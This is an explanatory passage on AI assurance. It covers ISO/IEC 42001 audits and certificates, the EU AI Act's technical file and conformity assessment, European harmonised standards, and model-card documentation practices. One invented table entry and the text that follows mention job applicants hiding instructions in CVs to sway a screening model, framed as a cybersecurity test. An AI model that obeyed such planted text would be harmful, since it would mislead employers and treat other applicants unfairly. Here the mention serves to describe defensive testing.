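In stage 2, the auditors interview staff, watch them work and examine records, usually on site but sometimes partly remotely. They check that the management system works in practice and that the firm follows "its own policies, objectives and procedures". They must also confirm that the firm has identified the controls it needs and achieved the objectives it set.

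Auditors can't read everything, so they take samples. Suppose the firm's own procedure calls for a recovery test before each software update. It has released 200 updates, and ten of them went out without a test. If the auditors pick ten updates at random, the chance that they miss all the untested ones is

(190/200) × (189/199) × … × (181/191) ≈ 0.59.

They would have to check about 51 updates for a 95% chance of finding at least one. An experienced auditor would improve the odds by choosing updates that staff had released in a hurry. Some uncertainty always remains, though, and the audit report must include a disclaimer about sampling.

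If the auditors find an untested update, they record a nonconformity, a failure to meet a specific requirement. A major nonconformity is one that casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, and the certifier must verify that the firm has corrected it before granting the certificate. For a minor one, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. The auditors must not suggest the solution, because they would then be judging their own advice at the next audit. People who took no part in the audit decide whether to grant the certificate.

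The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year before the renewal audit. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, produced no findings. Its certificate covers four services, including Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models. The result is good evidence that AWS has maintained its management system, but the audit did not test the models on Bedrock.

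The auditors compare the firm with its own procedures, so an ambitious procedure is easier to breach. A rival that promised only one recovery test a year could release 200 updates, run one test and have no nonconformity on this point. The auditors could still object if the risk assessment, which the rival also writes itself, showed a need for more frequent tests.

### How much preparation and how many faults?

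Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that certifying the management system for Granite, IBM's family of language models, took less than three months and resulted in zero nonconformities. Le Hors and Leist report zero major nonconformities in *IBM's Open Source AI Security Baseline Framework*. Both can be true, but the second wording leaves open the possibility of minor nonconformities. Only the audit report would show whether there were any, and certifiers keep audit reports confidential unless the client agrees to release them.

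Some consultancies offer to speed up certification. E Com Security Solutions advertises help from the first assessment through both audit stages, typically within two weeks, and says every client it has guided passed at the first attempt. A company that already keeps good records might manage this honestly. A company starting from nothing could write its policies in two weeks, but it would have almost no logs or reviews to show that staff follow them. A buyer should therefore ask how long the management system had been running before the audit, and look at a few records from ordinary working days.

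### Who may carry out the audit

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), deals mainly with the competence and independence of certifiers. Under the clauses that NABCB reproduces, each auditor needs an education equivalent to university level, four years of work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of auditing management systems. The team as a whole must understand the client's type of AI and business sector, understand the law on AI, and be familiar with ISO/IEC 42005 and 23894.

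One year is not long for someone who has to judge the risk assessment of a leading AI laboratory. The certifier can bring in technical experts to advise the auditors, which helps if it chooses them well. Because AI auditing is so new, team leaders can count information security audits in place of AI audits for up to two years after the year of publication.

Certifiers may not advise their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out the clients' internal audits. They also may not outsource the certification. Before the audit, the client must tell the certifier which information it considers too sensitive to share, which may include source code and raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that information, so a company can hold a valid certificate even if the auditors never saw its code.

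Several well-known certificates are older than these rules. AWS announced its certification in November 2024, and Anthropic (2025) followed on 13 January 2025. Their certifiers already had to follow the general standard, but not the additional requirements for AI.

### Reading a certificate line by line

Anthropic's announcement describes the certificate as independent validation of its framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks. It names Schellman as the certifier and refers readers to the company's Trust Center for the certificate, which sets out the scope. In a public register, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) confirms that the certificate exists and gives a date and a description of the standard, but no scope.

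Automation Anywhere, a Californian company that sells AI software for automating office work, has published its certificate in full. The table covers the main entries in the *Certificate of Registration* (2025), which the certifier A-LIGN issued.

| Entry | What a buyer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Scope: "All AI based automation software products", platforms and solutions delivered to customers | The management system covers the whole range of AI products, including agents. |
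| "Custom homegrown models and third party LLMs" | It also covers the use of language models from suppliers such as Microsoft and Google. The certificate is not evidence of how those suppliers trained them. |
| Hosted in cloud environments that the company manages | A customer who runs the software on its own servers should ask whether the certificate applies. |
| Roles: AI provider and AI user | The company supplies AI and uses it. The entry omits "AI producer", the ISO/IEC term for a developer, although the scope includes homegrown models. A buyer could ask why. |
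| Statement of applicability, version 1.2, 4 June 2025 | A list of controls exists, but the buyer has to request it to see which ones the company left out. |
| 21 October 2025 to 21 October 2028 | The certificate may outlast many versions of the software. |

At the foot of the page, A-LIGN states that the certificate "shall in no way imply" that the company's products, processes or services are certified. This applies even to products within the scope, which identifies what the company manages under the certified system. A buyer could easily mistake the scope for a list of products that passed a test.

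The certificate is therefore much better evidence for some claims than for others.

| Claim | Support from the certificate |
|---|---|
| The company has a procedure for assessing AI risks and follows it. | Strong, because auditors checked this directly, though on a sample. |
| It tests its AI before release. | Moderate, if the statement of applicability includes verification and validation. The company chose the tests. |
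| It obeys the law on AI. | Limited. Auditors consider whether the management system can help it do so, but they do not carry out a legal compliance audit. |
| Its agents seldom take a wrong action. | Weak. The standard contains no maximum error rate. |
| Its software recovers from a crash within five minutes. | Weak, unless the company set this as an objective and shows the buyer the results. |

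Careful management is still weak evidence for the last two claims. But a careful company may be attempting something very difficult, so its agents could make more mistakes than a careless rival's simple chatbot.

### "Certified" models

Announcements of certification do not always distinguish the company from the product. The title of Russ Elmer's post, *ServiceNow achieves ISO certification for its AI management system* (2025), is accurate. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*, Bell (2025) writes that Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, attained the certification, but later explains that the standard concerns management systems. Gauthier and Leist correctly state that IBM's certificate is for a management system, but also quote an IBM vice-president who speaks of certification "for our flagship Granite models".

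The distinction between certifying an organisation and certifying a product can disappear when others repeat the news. TechRepublic's *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* reported that the models "are ISO 42001 certified" and attributed the certification to ISO, which writes standards but doesn't certify anyone. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, certifiers must forbid clients to imply that a product is certified and must act on misleading references. They have less power over journalists, and a buyer who reads only the article may think that someone has tested the model.

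Certifiers do not claim to have tested how an AI system performs. Danny Manimbo, who runs Schellman's ISO and AI services, wrote in *Understanding ISO 42001* (2026) that the standard "does not regulate AI outputs or mandate specific technical approaches". It would be unfair to criticise a management-system standard for not testing performance, but it is fair to criticise people who use the certificate as evidence of it.

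### From a NIST outcome to an ISO control

NIST hosts a crosswalk that pairs the outcomes in its framework with clauses and controls from the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. A company that already follows the framework can use it to find the corresponding parts of the standard. The crosswalk has some errors, such as labelling the control on AI policy "Customers" in one place, but the pairings are clear enough to trace three characteristics from one document to the other.

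| NIST outcome | Matching ISO controls | What the controls produce |
|---|---|---|
| Security and resilience (2.7) | Development data, roles, alignment with other policies, impact assessment process, development objectives, design documentation, objectives for responsible use | Objectives, responsibilities and descriptions |
| Explainability (2.9) | Data provenance, deployment, technical documentation, information for users | A record of where the data came from, a deployment plan, a technical description and instructions |
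| Validity and reliability (2.5) | Verification and validation, deployment, technical documentation, information for users | Test methods and criteria, as well as the documents in the row above |

Neither NIST nor ISO/IEC sets a performance level for resilience. Under MEASURE 2.7, organisations at least evaluate resilience, but none of the seven matching controls is a test. The crosswalk pairs the control on verification and validation with 12 NIST outcomes, including those on validity and safety, but not with those on resilience or explainability. A compliance manager who relied on these pairings could collect a policy, a job description and a design document and mark resilience as covered, even if nobody had tested it, for example by switching off a server.

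A company that implements the whole standard is less likely to make this mistake, because it has to consider verification and validation anyway. It may also address resilience in its information security policies, which could explain why the crosswalk includes alignment with other policies.

The control on deployment can also bring explainability into the audit. It has organisations check that a system meets the appropriate requirements before release. A lender might require the reasons in its refusal letters to pass a fidelity test, and the auditors could then ask for the result. If it required only that every letter contain a reason, they could ask only for the letters. The audit therefore covers a performance requirement only if the company, a customer or the law has set one.

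The provisions on validity also differ. MEASURE 2.5 calls for the organisation to demonstrate that its system is valid, while the matching ISO control calls for it to define and document its testing methods and criteria. The ISO/IEC guidance mentions acceptable error rates as a possible criterion but lets the organisation set the figure.

### The case for certifying outcomes

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, want independent certification to go further and cover what AI systems do for the people who use them. Their paper, published by the Digital Trust Council in July 2026, compares ten instruments, including ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework, the EU AI Act and a set of safety benchmarks. They chose one for each type of instrument rather than trying to cover the field. They then scored each from public documents as strong, partial or none on several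 dimensions. (The text mentions eight dimensions, but the table of scores has seven.)

ISO/IEC 42001 scored "strong" on assurance, coverage of the life cycle and credibility, and "partial" on measurement and legitimacy. It scored "none" on impact and on market signalling (whether buyers and others can use the result to tell systems apart). None of the ten instruments requires evidence that a system benefits anyone. Papakonstantinou and colleagues object that nothing else fills this gap, but they do not fault the individual instruments, most of which were designed for risk management or compliance.

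The scores are informed judgments from desk research, since the researchers did not observe audits or measure how certified systems perform. The score of "none" for market signalling seems too low. AWS, Microsoft, IBM and Anthropic all advertised their certificates, presumably because they expected customers to care. The certificate therefore has some value as a signal, but it can't help a buyer choose between two certified companies.

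Under the proposal, an independent body would evaluate deployed systems, including the people and procedures around them, and award certificates at several levels. The lowest level would require evidence that many companies already collect, such as red-team results and incident records. Each higher level would require better evidence of benefit. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare this with LEED, which awards green buildings one of four levels, and with SOC 2, a voluntary audit of data security that became almost compulsory once large customers demanded it from suppliers.

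SOC 2 is good evidence that buyers can make a certificate widespread, but the paper gives no figures on whether it reduced security breaches. Certifying outcomes would also be difficult, as the sepsis alert shows, because a certificate earned at one hospital could have misled another. Each certificate would have to specify the setting, and an update to the model might invalidate it. A certificate for a management system avoids these problems because it covers the procedure for handling new settings and updates, but it does not establish how well the AI system works in any of them.

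Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer three other objections. They respond to the worry that companies lack the means to measure outcomes by saying that the lowest level would need little new evidence. They see certification as an addition to regulation, which moves more slowly, and point to a Connecticut law of June 2026 that creates a pilot programme for independent verification organisations. They concede that buyers may not care enough, so they want certificates built into purchasing rules, insurance prices and investors' checks. Buyers could start on a smaller scale by asking certified suppliers for test results along with the certificate.

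### Do certified organisations get better results?

Research on older standards suggests that certifying a process can improve its results. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Those certified under ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, reduced their emissions more than the others did, even after adjusting for earlier emissions and compliance records. ISO 14001 sets no emission limits, so a standard without performance requirements can apparently still affect performance.

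The evidence for ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, is more mixed. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared adopters with similar non-adopters in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. The adopters were more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. The study did not measure whether the companies' products improved.

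As with the NIST framework, better-run companies may be more likely to sign up, and the statistical adjustments in these studies can't fully remove that advantage. AI failures are also harder to count than tonnes of pollution, because many go unnoticed or unreported. ISO/IEC 42001 is only three years old, so researchers have had little time to find out whether certified companies' AI systems fail less often.

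## The EU AI Act: the technical file for a high-risk system

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation, whereas the EU AI Act requires a technical file on each high-risk system. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must write the file before sale and keep it up to date. The Act lists what the file must contain, including test reports. But it sets no minimum level of performance, and for most uses on its high-risk list, only the provider has to check the file before the system goes on sale.

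### Which systems need a file, and from when

The Act classes two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as scoring people's credit, ranking emergency calls and filtering job applications. The ambulance service's call-ranking system and the lender's model would both be in this group. The second covers AI in products regulated by EU safety law, such as medical devices, if that law requires an independent check of the product.

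A provider may conclude that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt. The provider must document that assessment before sale, and authorities can ask to see it. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so typical CV-screening software would not qualify.

The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for products. In July 2026 an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. According to the preamble, technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

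A system already on the market on its compliance date needs a technical file only if its design later changes significantly. A provider that launches CV-screening software in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years without a file if it makes no significant design changes. Few software companies will avoid such changes for that long, although the Act does not make clear whether retraining a model on new data counts as one. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

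### From properties to legal duties

Articles 9 to 15 contain the main requirements for a high-risk system. The European Commission publishes the amended text online, with one page for each article.

| Article | What the provider must do | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Risk management | Identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them and test the system | How much remaining risk is "acceptable" |
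| 10. Data | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible | How representative is sufficient |
| 11. Technical documentation | Write the file and keep it up to date | How much detail to give |
| 12. Record-keeping | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | Which events most systems must log |
| 13. Transparency | Give customers instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and limits | How low the accuracy may be |
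| 14. Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee and stop it | How quickly it must stop |
| 15. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve an "appropriate" level of each | What level is appropriate |

Under Article 11, the file must "demonstrate" that the system complies, which is a stricter test than most of NIST's outcomes. A company can meet MEASURE 2.7 by documenting that its system is fragile, but under the Act the same result could be evidence that the provider has broken the law.

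The Act doesn't tell a provider how robust a system must be. Article 15 of the Act calls for systems that are "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and AAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, an engineering guide, notes that the Act does not clearly define the three terms in its title. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a guide from a German research institute, includes yes-or-no items for showing compliance. One is whether the system "has documented its accuracy, error rates and limits", and a provider could truthfully answer yes even if the error rate were very high.

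Article 9 requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. NIST's framework has no such rule. The provider still chooses the threshold under Article 9, but must do so before testing.

### The file, item by item

Suppose a firm with 80 employees sells software that reads CVs and recommends which applicants an employer should interview. Its technical file has to cover the nine items in the European Commission's *Annex IV*. The entries below are invented.

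| Item | Sample entry | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | "Version 4.2 reads CVs and recommends whom to interview. Recruiters use it in a web browser." | Description |
| 2(a)–(c). Development, design and architecture | "We adapted another company's language model to predict which applicants recruiters would invite." | Description |
| 2(d). Data | "We trained it on 120,000 applications to 40 employers between 2019 and 2025." | Description |
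| 2(e). Human oversight | "Recruiters need to see the passages behind each recommendation and be able to reverse it." | Description |
| 2(f). Planned changes | "We will retrain the model every six months." | Description |
| 2(g). Validation and testing | "The system missed 28 of 400 qualified applicants." (With test logs and a signed, dated report.) | Test result |
| 2(h). Cybersecurity | "The software deletes hidden text, which some applicants use to slip instructions to the model." | Description |
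| 3. Performance, limits and control | "The system missed 5% of qualified men and 10% of qualified women. It is unsuitable for CVs in languages other than English." | Test result and description |
| 4. Choice of metrics | "We count missed applicants because recruiters seldom read the CVs that the system rejects." | Description |
| 5. Risk management | "A committee reviews the list of risks every three months." | Description |
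| 6. Changes so far | "Version 4.1 stopped using postcodes." | Description |
| 7. Standards | "We applied no harmonised standard. Our own methods are as follows." | Description |
| 8. Declaration of conformity | "This system complies with the AI Act." (Signed.) | Statement |
| 9. Monitoring after sale | "Every three months, customers will tell us whom they interviewed." | Description |

Most of the file describes the system or the firm's plans. Only item 2(g) explicitly calls for test reports, and item 3 gives the accuracy figures for the people on whom customers will use the system. Other items can also contain results. For example, the firm could test the system on 200 CVs with hidden instructions and report how many changed the recommendation. This would be much better evidence of security than the entry in the table.

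Item 2(g) requires "all test reports", so a firm that ran five tests and filed only the report on the best one would have an incomplete file. But a reader would have trouble finding out about the other four. The firm must also describe the main characteristics of the test data, but it does not have to include the data in the file.

Under item 2(b), the firm must state what the system is designed to optimise for. This system optimises for agreement with past recruiters, so the test measures how well the software imitates them, and they may have overlooked good applicants for years. Epic's first sepsis model had a similar weakness because it learned to predict the cases that clinicians had already recognised.

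### One test, two verdicts

Before the test, the firm decided it wanted 95% confidence that the system misses no more than 10% of qualified applicants. The last column below gives the highest miss rate compatible with each result at that confidence level.

| Group | Qualified applicants | Missed | Miss rate | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 400 | 28 | 7% | 9.5% |
| Men | 250 | 13 | 5% | 8% |
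| Women | 150 | 15 | 10% | 15% |

The system passes if the firm applies its limit to all applicants together, but fails for women if the firm applies the same limit to men and women separately. The sample is too small to show whether the system treats women worse. Item 3 would at least require the firm to disclose both rates. The Act does not specify how large a gap is too large, though separate laws on discrimination may.

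Testing for other kinds of bias is harder because the firm may need sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity or disabilities. The Omnibus lets more companies use such data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. For example, they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or sooner if the retention period ends. This protects applicants, but nobody can later rerun the test on the same data.

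### A shorter form for smaller firms

The original Act let small and medium-sized firms provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and outside assessors must accept. The Omnibus extends this option to "small mid-caps", companies that are too large to count as small or medium-sized but have fewer than 750 employees. Small firms without partner or linked companies may also simplify parts of their quality management system.

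All nine items remain, so how much evidence a reader loses will depend on how much detail the form requires for each. A shorter description of the software's architecture would probably do little harm. Reducing the test report to a single percentage would remove the separate figures for men and women. An applicant faces the same risk regardless of the provider's size.

### Logs and how long to keep them

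The technical file records how the system performed in tests. An investigator needs the logs to find out how it handled a particular applicant. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The Act lists minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so the CV firm can decide whether to log each applicant's score, the version of the model and any change the recruiter made.

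*Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to keep the technical file for ten years after the system goes on the market. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, also reproduced by the firm, requires the provider to keep any logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, such as data-protection law, provides otherwise. AAI Institute's *Record keeping* explains that the employer using the software must also keep logs for at least six months.

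An applicant who complains after eight months might therefore find that both companies have deleted the logs. The file would still show how the system treated 400 people in a test, but not why it rejected this applicant. Authorities could argue that six months is too short for recruitment, since the retention period has to suit the system's purpose, but the logs would already be gone.

### Who checks the file

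Under *Article 43*, providers assess their own systems for every use in Annex III except biometrics. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists the steps. The CV firm checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and reads its technical file to judge whether the software complies. It also checks that its development process and monitoring plans match the file. It could do all of this by reviewing documents, because the tests come earlier, under Article 9.

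According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.43*, providers of biometric systems can choose self-assessment only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise, they have to use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out assessments.

AI in a regulated product goes through the procedure that already applies to the product, which may involve a notified body. The Omnibus clarifies that adding AI does not by itself require a notified body. But to self-assess using harmonised standards, a manufacturer must also apply standards or specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

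Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and can ask the provider for further tests. If those tests do not satisfy it, the notified body must run suitable tests of its own, which an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor is not required to do.

Self-assessment has some value because the provider has to sign a declaration and can face large fines if the system does not comply. The Act limits outside assessment at first because, according to its preamble, certifiers have little experience with these uses of AI. But a self-assessment would repeat any mistake the provider made in its tests, such as treating past recruiters' choices as the right answers.

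After sale, national market surveillance authorities can demand much more. Under the 2024 text of the Act, which ETO AGORA reproduces, they can obtain the documentation and the training, validation and test data. They can also see the source code if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have been insufficient. If the system does not comply, they can order the provider to correct it or take it off the market. The Commission's AI Office has these powers instead for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The CV firm bought its model from another company, so it would deal with a national authority.

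Equality bodies and other agencies that protect fundamental rights can also get the file. Under the Omnibus, they request it through the market surveillance authority, which has to obtain it from the provider or employer if necessary. If the documents are not enough to establish whether the software discriminates, these agencies can ask the authority to organise a technical test. For many Annex III systems, this could be the first test by anyone outside the company. It will only happen if someone suspects a problem, and a polite rejection seldom gives an applicant much reason to suspect one.

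### Harmonised standards and their status

Harmonised standards are European standards that can give a provider the presumption of conformity. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, a February 2026 white paper by Piercosma Bisconti and Marcello Galisai of Sapienza University of Rome, explains how this works. An annex to each standard maps its clauses to articles of the Act, and consultants appointed by the Commission check the mapping. The provider can then cite the standard instead of justifying its own method in detail. It must still comply with the Act, and an authority can show that it has not.

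The presumption applies only once the European Commission has reviewed the published standard and cited it in the Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The table shows the standards' status in July 2026 and draws on Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft standard.

| Subject | Document | Status |
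|---|---|---|
| Quality management: how the provider organises its work to meet the Act | EN 18286 | Published |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Trustworthiness framework: logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Draft |
| Bias: concepts, measures and requirements | prEN 18283 | Draft |
| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft |
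| Evaluation methods for computer vision | prEN 18281 | Draft |
| Framework for conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Draft |

Earlier plans for the trustworthiness framework also covered accuracy and robustness, but neither is among the three parts on this list. The computer vision draft covers accuracy only for computer vision systems, so it doesn't apply to the software that handles CVs. An international standard on evaluating language software is also still in development.

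EN 18286 may not yet give providers a presumption of conformity. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* calls it a harmonised standard, adopted on 12 July 2026 and taking effect on 14 October. But iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from about the time of the final vote in June, marks it "Not Harmonized". A provider should look for the citation in the Official Journal before relying on the standard. Even then, the presumption would concern the provider's quality management, not the accuracy of its software.

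CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the risk-management draft went out to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. This stage, called the enquiry, may be the last chance to change the text. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that the late AI standards could skip the formal vote if the enquiry had a positive outcome. Comments from the enquiry would then go into the next version, so some first editions may appear with faults that reviewers have already pointed out. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that the faster procedure, which also included a smaller drafting group, could undermine consensus. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary. Without any standards, however, every provider has to devise its own proof of compliance.

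### Tests that give a different answer each time

Bisconti and Galisai argue that standards normally depend on methods that independent laboratories can repeat with consistent results, and that such methods are often lacking for AI. The same model can give different outputs for the same input. Engineers can prevent this by fixing the random seed, the hardware and the software versions, but a test under those conditions may not resemble real use, where loads vary and models change. Benchmarks also often reward superficial pattern matching, and a small change in the data can cause a large drop in performance.

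They therefore propose to define reproducibility as stable measured properties rather than identical outputs. A laboratory would first measure the system with all conditions fixed, then vary them in controlled ways and report how much the results changed, with confidence intervals. Providers would supply a packaged test environment so that others could easily rerun the tests.

This is a sensible definition, but a stable average can hide unstable decisions. Suppose two CV systems each miss exactly 28 of 400 qualified applicants in every run. The first always misses the same 28 people, while the second misses a different random 28 each time. Both have a perfectly stable miss rate of 7%. With the second system, the chance that a qualified applicant gets different recommendations in two runs is

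2 × 0.07 × 0.93 ≈ 13%.

A provider could reveal this by also measuring how often individual recommendations change.

The rest of the proposed scheme connects such tests to the provider's daily work. For each hazard, the provider would choose controls, decide how to verify and validate them, and make someone responsible. It would link its claims to the evidence in an assurance case, update the case whenever it retrained the model, and decide in advance which changes require a new evaluation. One of the most useful suggestions is a statement of scope that lists the functions tested, the interactions not yet tested and a schedule for testing them. The white paper includes no trial on a real system, so it provides no evidence of what the scheme would cost or how many faults it would find.

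### Why the standards avoid fixed thresholds

The published descriptions of the European standards mention processes, measures and evaluation methods, but no pass/fail thresholds. Bisconti and Galisai defend leaving thresholds out of general standards. An error rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in a tool that helps doctors diagnose patients. The harm also depends on how people use the output, for example whether recruiters read the CVs that the software rejects.

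They would put the thresholds in separate standards for each sector. A clinical standard could use the general test methods and add a minimum sensitivity and specificity at stated rates of disease. That kind of requirement would have exposed Epic's first sepsis model. The argument depends on these sector standards, because without them the provider sets its own thresholds. None of the European standards on the Luxembourg list is specific to recruitment, so the CV firm would choose its own 10% limit, which an authority could challenge after sale.

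When nobody knows the right threshold, Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require a staged release with close monitoring. The CV firm could start with two employers whose recruiters still read every application, and count the qualified applicants the software would have rejected.

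## Documents published for outsiders: model cards and hiring audits

Authorities can demand the technical file that the EU AI Act requires, but a job applicant or a patient normally won't see it. However, many AI developers publish short documents about their models, and New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of some hiring tools. Outsiders can count these documents and check them for gaps, which they can't do with a company's internal files.

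A published document can fail its readers in different ways, only some of which show up in a count. The table uses the ambulance service's call-ranking system as an example.

| Failure | Example | How an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|
| No document | The supplier publishes nothing about the system. | Search for it, which works only if the outsider knows that someone uses the system |
| An incomplete document | The supplier publishes an accuracy figure without the number of calls tested. | Compare the document with a template |
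| A complete document that does not bear on the property | The supplier publishes every detail of an accuracy test, but the buyer asked how fast the system recovers from a crash. | Work out what evidence the claim would need, then look for it |

### Where the format came from

Researchers proposed most of the formats in 2018 and 2019. Data statements and datasheets describe a dataset, including where it came from and who collected it. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed at Google in 2019, describe a trained model, its intended uses and its performance. FactSheets cover a whole AI service. Developers of the largest models now publish "system cards", which report safety tests and can be hundreds of pages long.

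*Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) compares the early formats and finds that none makes the test procedure a main subject of disclosure. Under these formats, a developer could describe a model at length without giving readers enough information to check any of its scores. The paper proposes a "Fairness Card" with details such as the prompts, the model's settings and how the testers counted refusals, so that an independent group could repeat a fairness audit.

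### NIST's draft on public documentation

In July 2026, NIST released a draft, NIST AI 300-1, that could become the basis of an international standard for such documents. It contains templates for describing datasets and models to the public. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) distinguishes what a document "shall" contain to conform from what it "should" contain. The templates are voluntary, so a "shall" binds only a company that claims to conform.

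The draft has two levels. The base templates list only broad fields and are meant to suit almost any organisation. The default profiles divide those fields into smaller ones and call for more information. The table shows how each level treats the eight main fields for a model.

| Field | Base template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: enough to tell which model the document describes | Required | Required |
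| Intended use | Optional | Recommended |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Required if outsiders can access the model under specific terms, otherwise recommended |
| Design | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Optional | Recommended |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Recommended |
| Governance: the organisation's own practices | Recommended | Recommended |

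The base template thus recommends that a company describe its processes but leaves test results optional. The default profile corrects this imbalance but still doesn't require any results. A supplier could conform to it with a document as short as this invented example: "CallRank 4.2 is a text model that ranks emergency calls by urgency. Customers may use it under the attached licence. Documentation version 1."

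If a company fills in the evaluation field, the material must be relevant for the document to conform. NIST defines the field as "evidence regarding the model's quality and fitness for use". The default profile recommends that the company state its test methods, describe the test data, and give its metrics and results. These fields could hold a good deal of useful evidence. For instance, the recommended description of the test data includes how people labelled it, so Epic could have disclosed there that it had identified sepsis from billing codes.

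Several details that would help readers judge the results are optional, including confidence intervals, results for separate groups of people, tests under unusual or hostile conditions, and evaluations by outsiders. A risk analysis is recommended only if someone has already publicly documented harm and traced it to the model or a similar one, so a new kind of model could go without one until it or a similar model had caused harm.

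The default profile is stricter about datasets than about models. If a dataset has a defined purpose, its provider must report how it checked that the data suit that purpose. A risk analysis is also required if the dataset or a similar one has caused public harm in the past. The corresponding fields for models are only recommended.

NIST has good reasons for requiring so little at the base level. The same template has to serve both a student who shares a small image classifier and a company that sells a medical model. A short list of requirements also makes adoption more likely. Industry told the agency that a common format would reduce the work of writing and reading documentation. Once many companies use the same fields, readers can easily notice when one is left blank.

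Anyone can also write a profile that raises the base template's requirements, but no profile can lower them. A hospital association could require results by age group, for example, and a certification scheme could make every recommendation mandatory. A company that claims conformity must state whether it means the base template or a particular profile, and a buyer should look for that statement first.

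### Models without systems

In all these fields, "model" means the architecture and parameters and excludes the surrounding software, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers. NIST had considered covering whole systems when it chose the topic, but its *Extended Outline* (2025) proposed limiting the standard to datasets and models.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, objected to that limit in its comments on the outline. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, CDT argued that many of AI's most serious risks come from how components interact. It pointed to several research frameworks for documenting systems and asked NIST at least to acknowledge the subject and commit to future work on it.

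The 2026 draft still excludes systems, but it states that NIST has left them to future work because it considers documentation practices at that level less mature. This meets part of CDT's fallback request. CDT found multiple frameworks to build on, while Amironesei and Dunietz refer to a "dearth of literature". They also say they found no principled way to include some components and leave out others, and they invited suggestions until 16 September.

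CDT got more of what it wanted on smaller points. It had asked NIST to clarify whether "robustness" meant resistance to attackers or steady performance under changing conditions, and the new field covers both. The draft also lets developers specify the training stage at which they used each dataset, as CDT wanted. But none of the evaluation fields mentions overlap between training and test data, which CDT had asked developers to disclose.

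The NIST template excludes systems, so it can miss important evidence about resilience and controllability. Waymo's cars waited at dark junctions because too many needed remote help at once, and OpenAI's halting mechanism acts on the infrastructure that runs its models. Neither fact is about a model's architecture or parameters. A company could fill in every field of the template without explaining how its service copes with a power cut or how quickly staff can stop it.

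### What published model cards contain

Most model cards are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), by researchers at Stanford and Hugging Face, analysed 32,111 of them. Most models with substantial downloads had a card, but some were much more informative than others. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Adding a card was moderately correlated with an increase in weekly downloads, so developers may have a commercial reason to write one.

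By January 2026, few popular models still lacked a model card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the site.

| Item | Models that have it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
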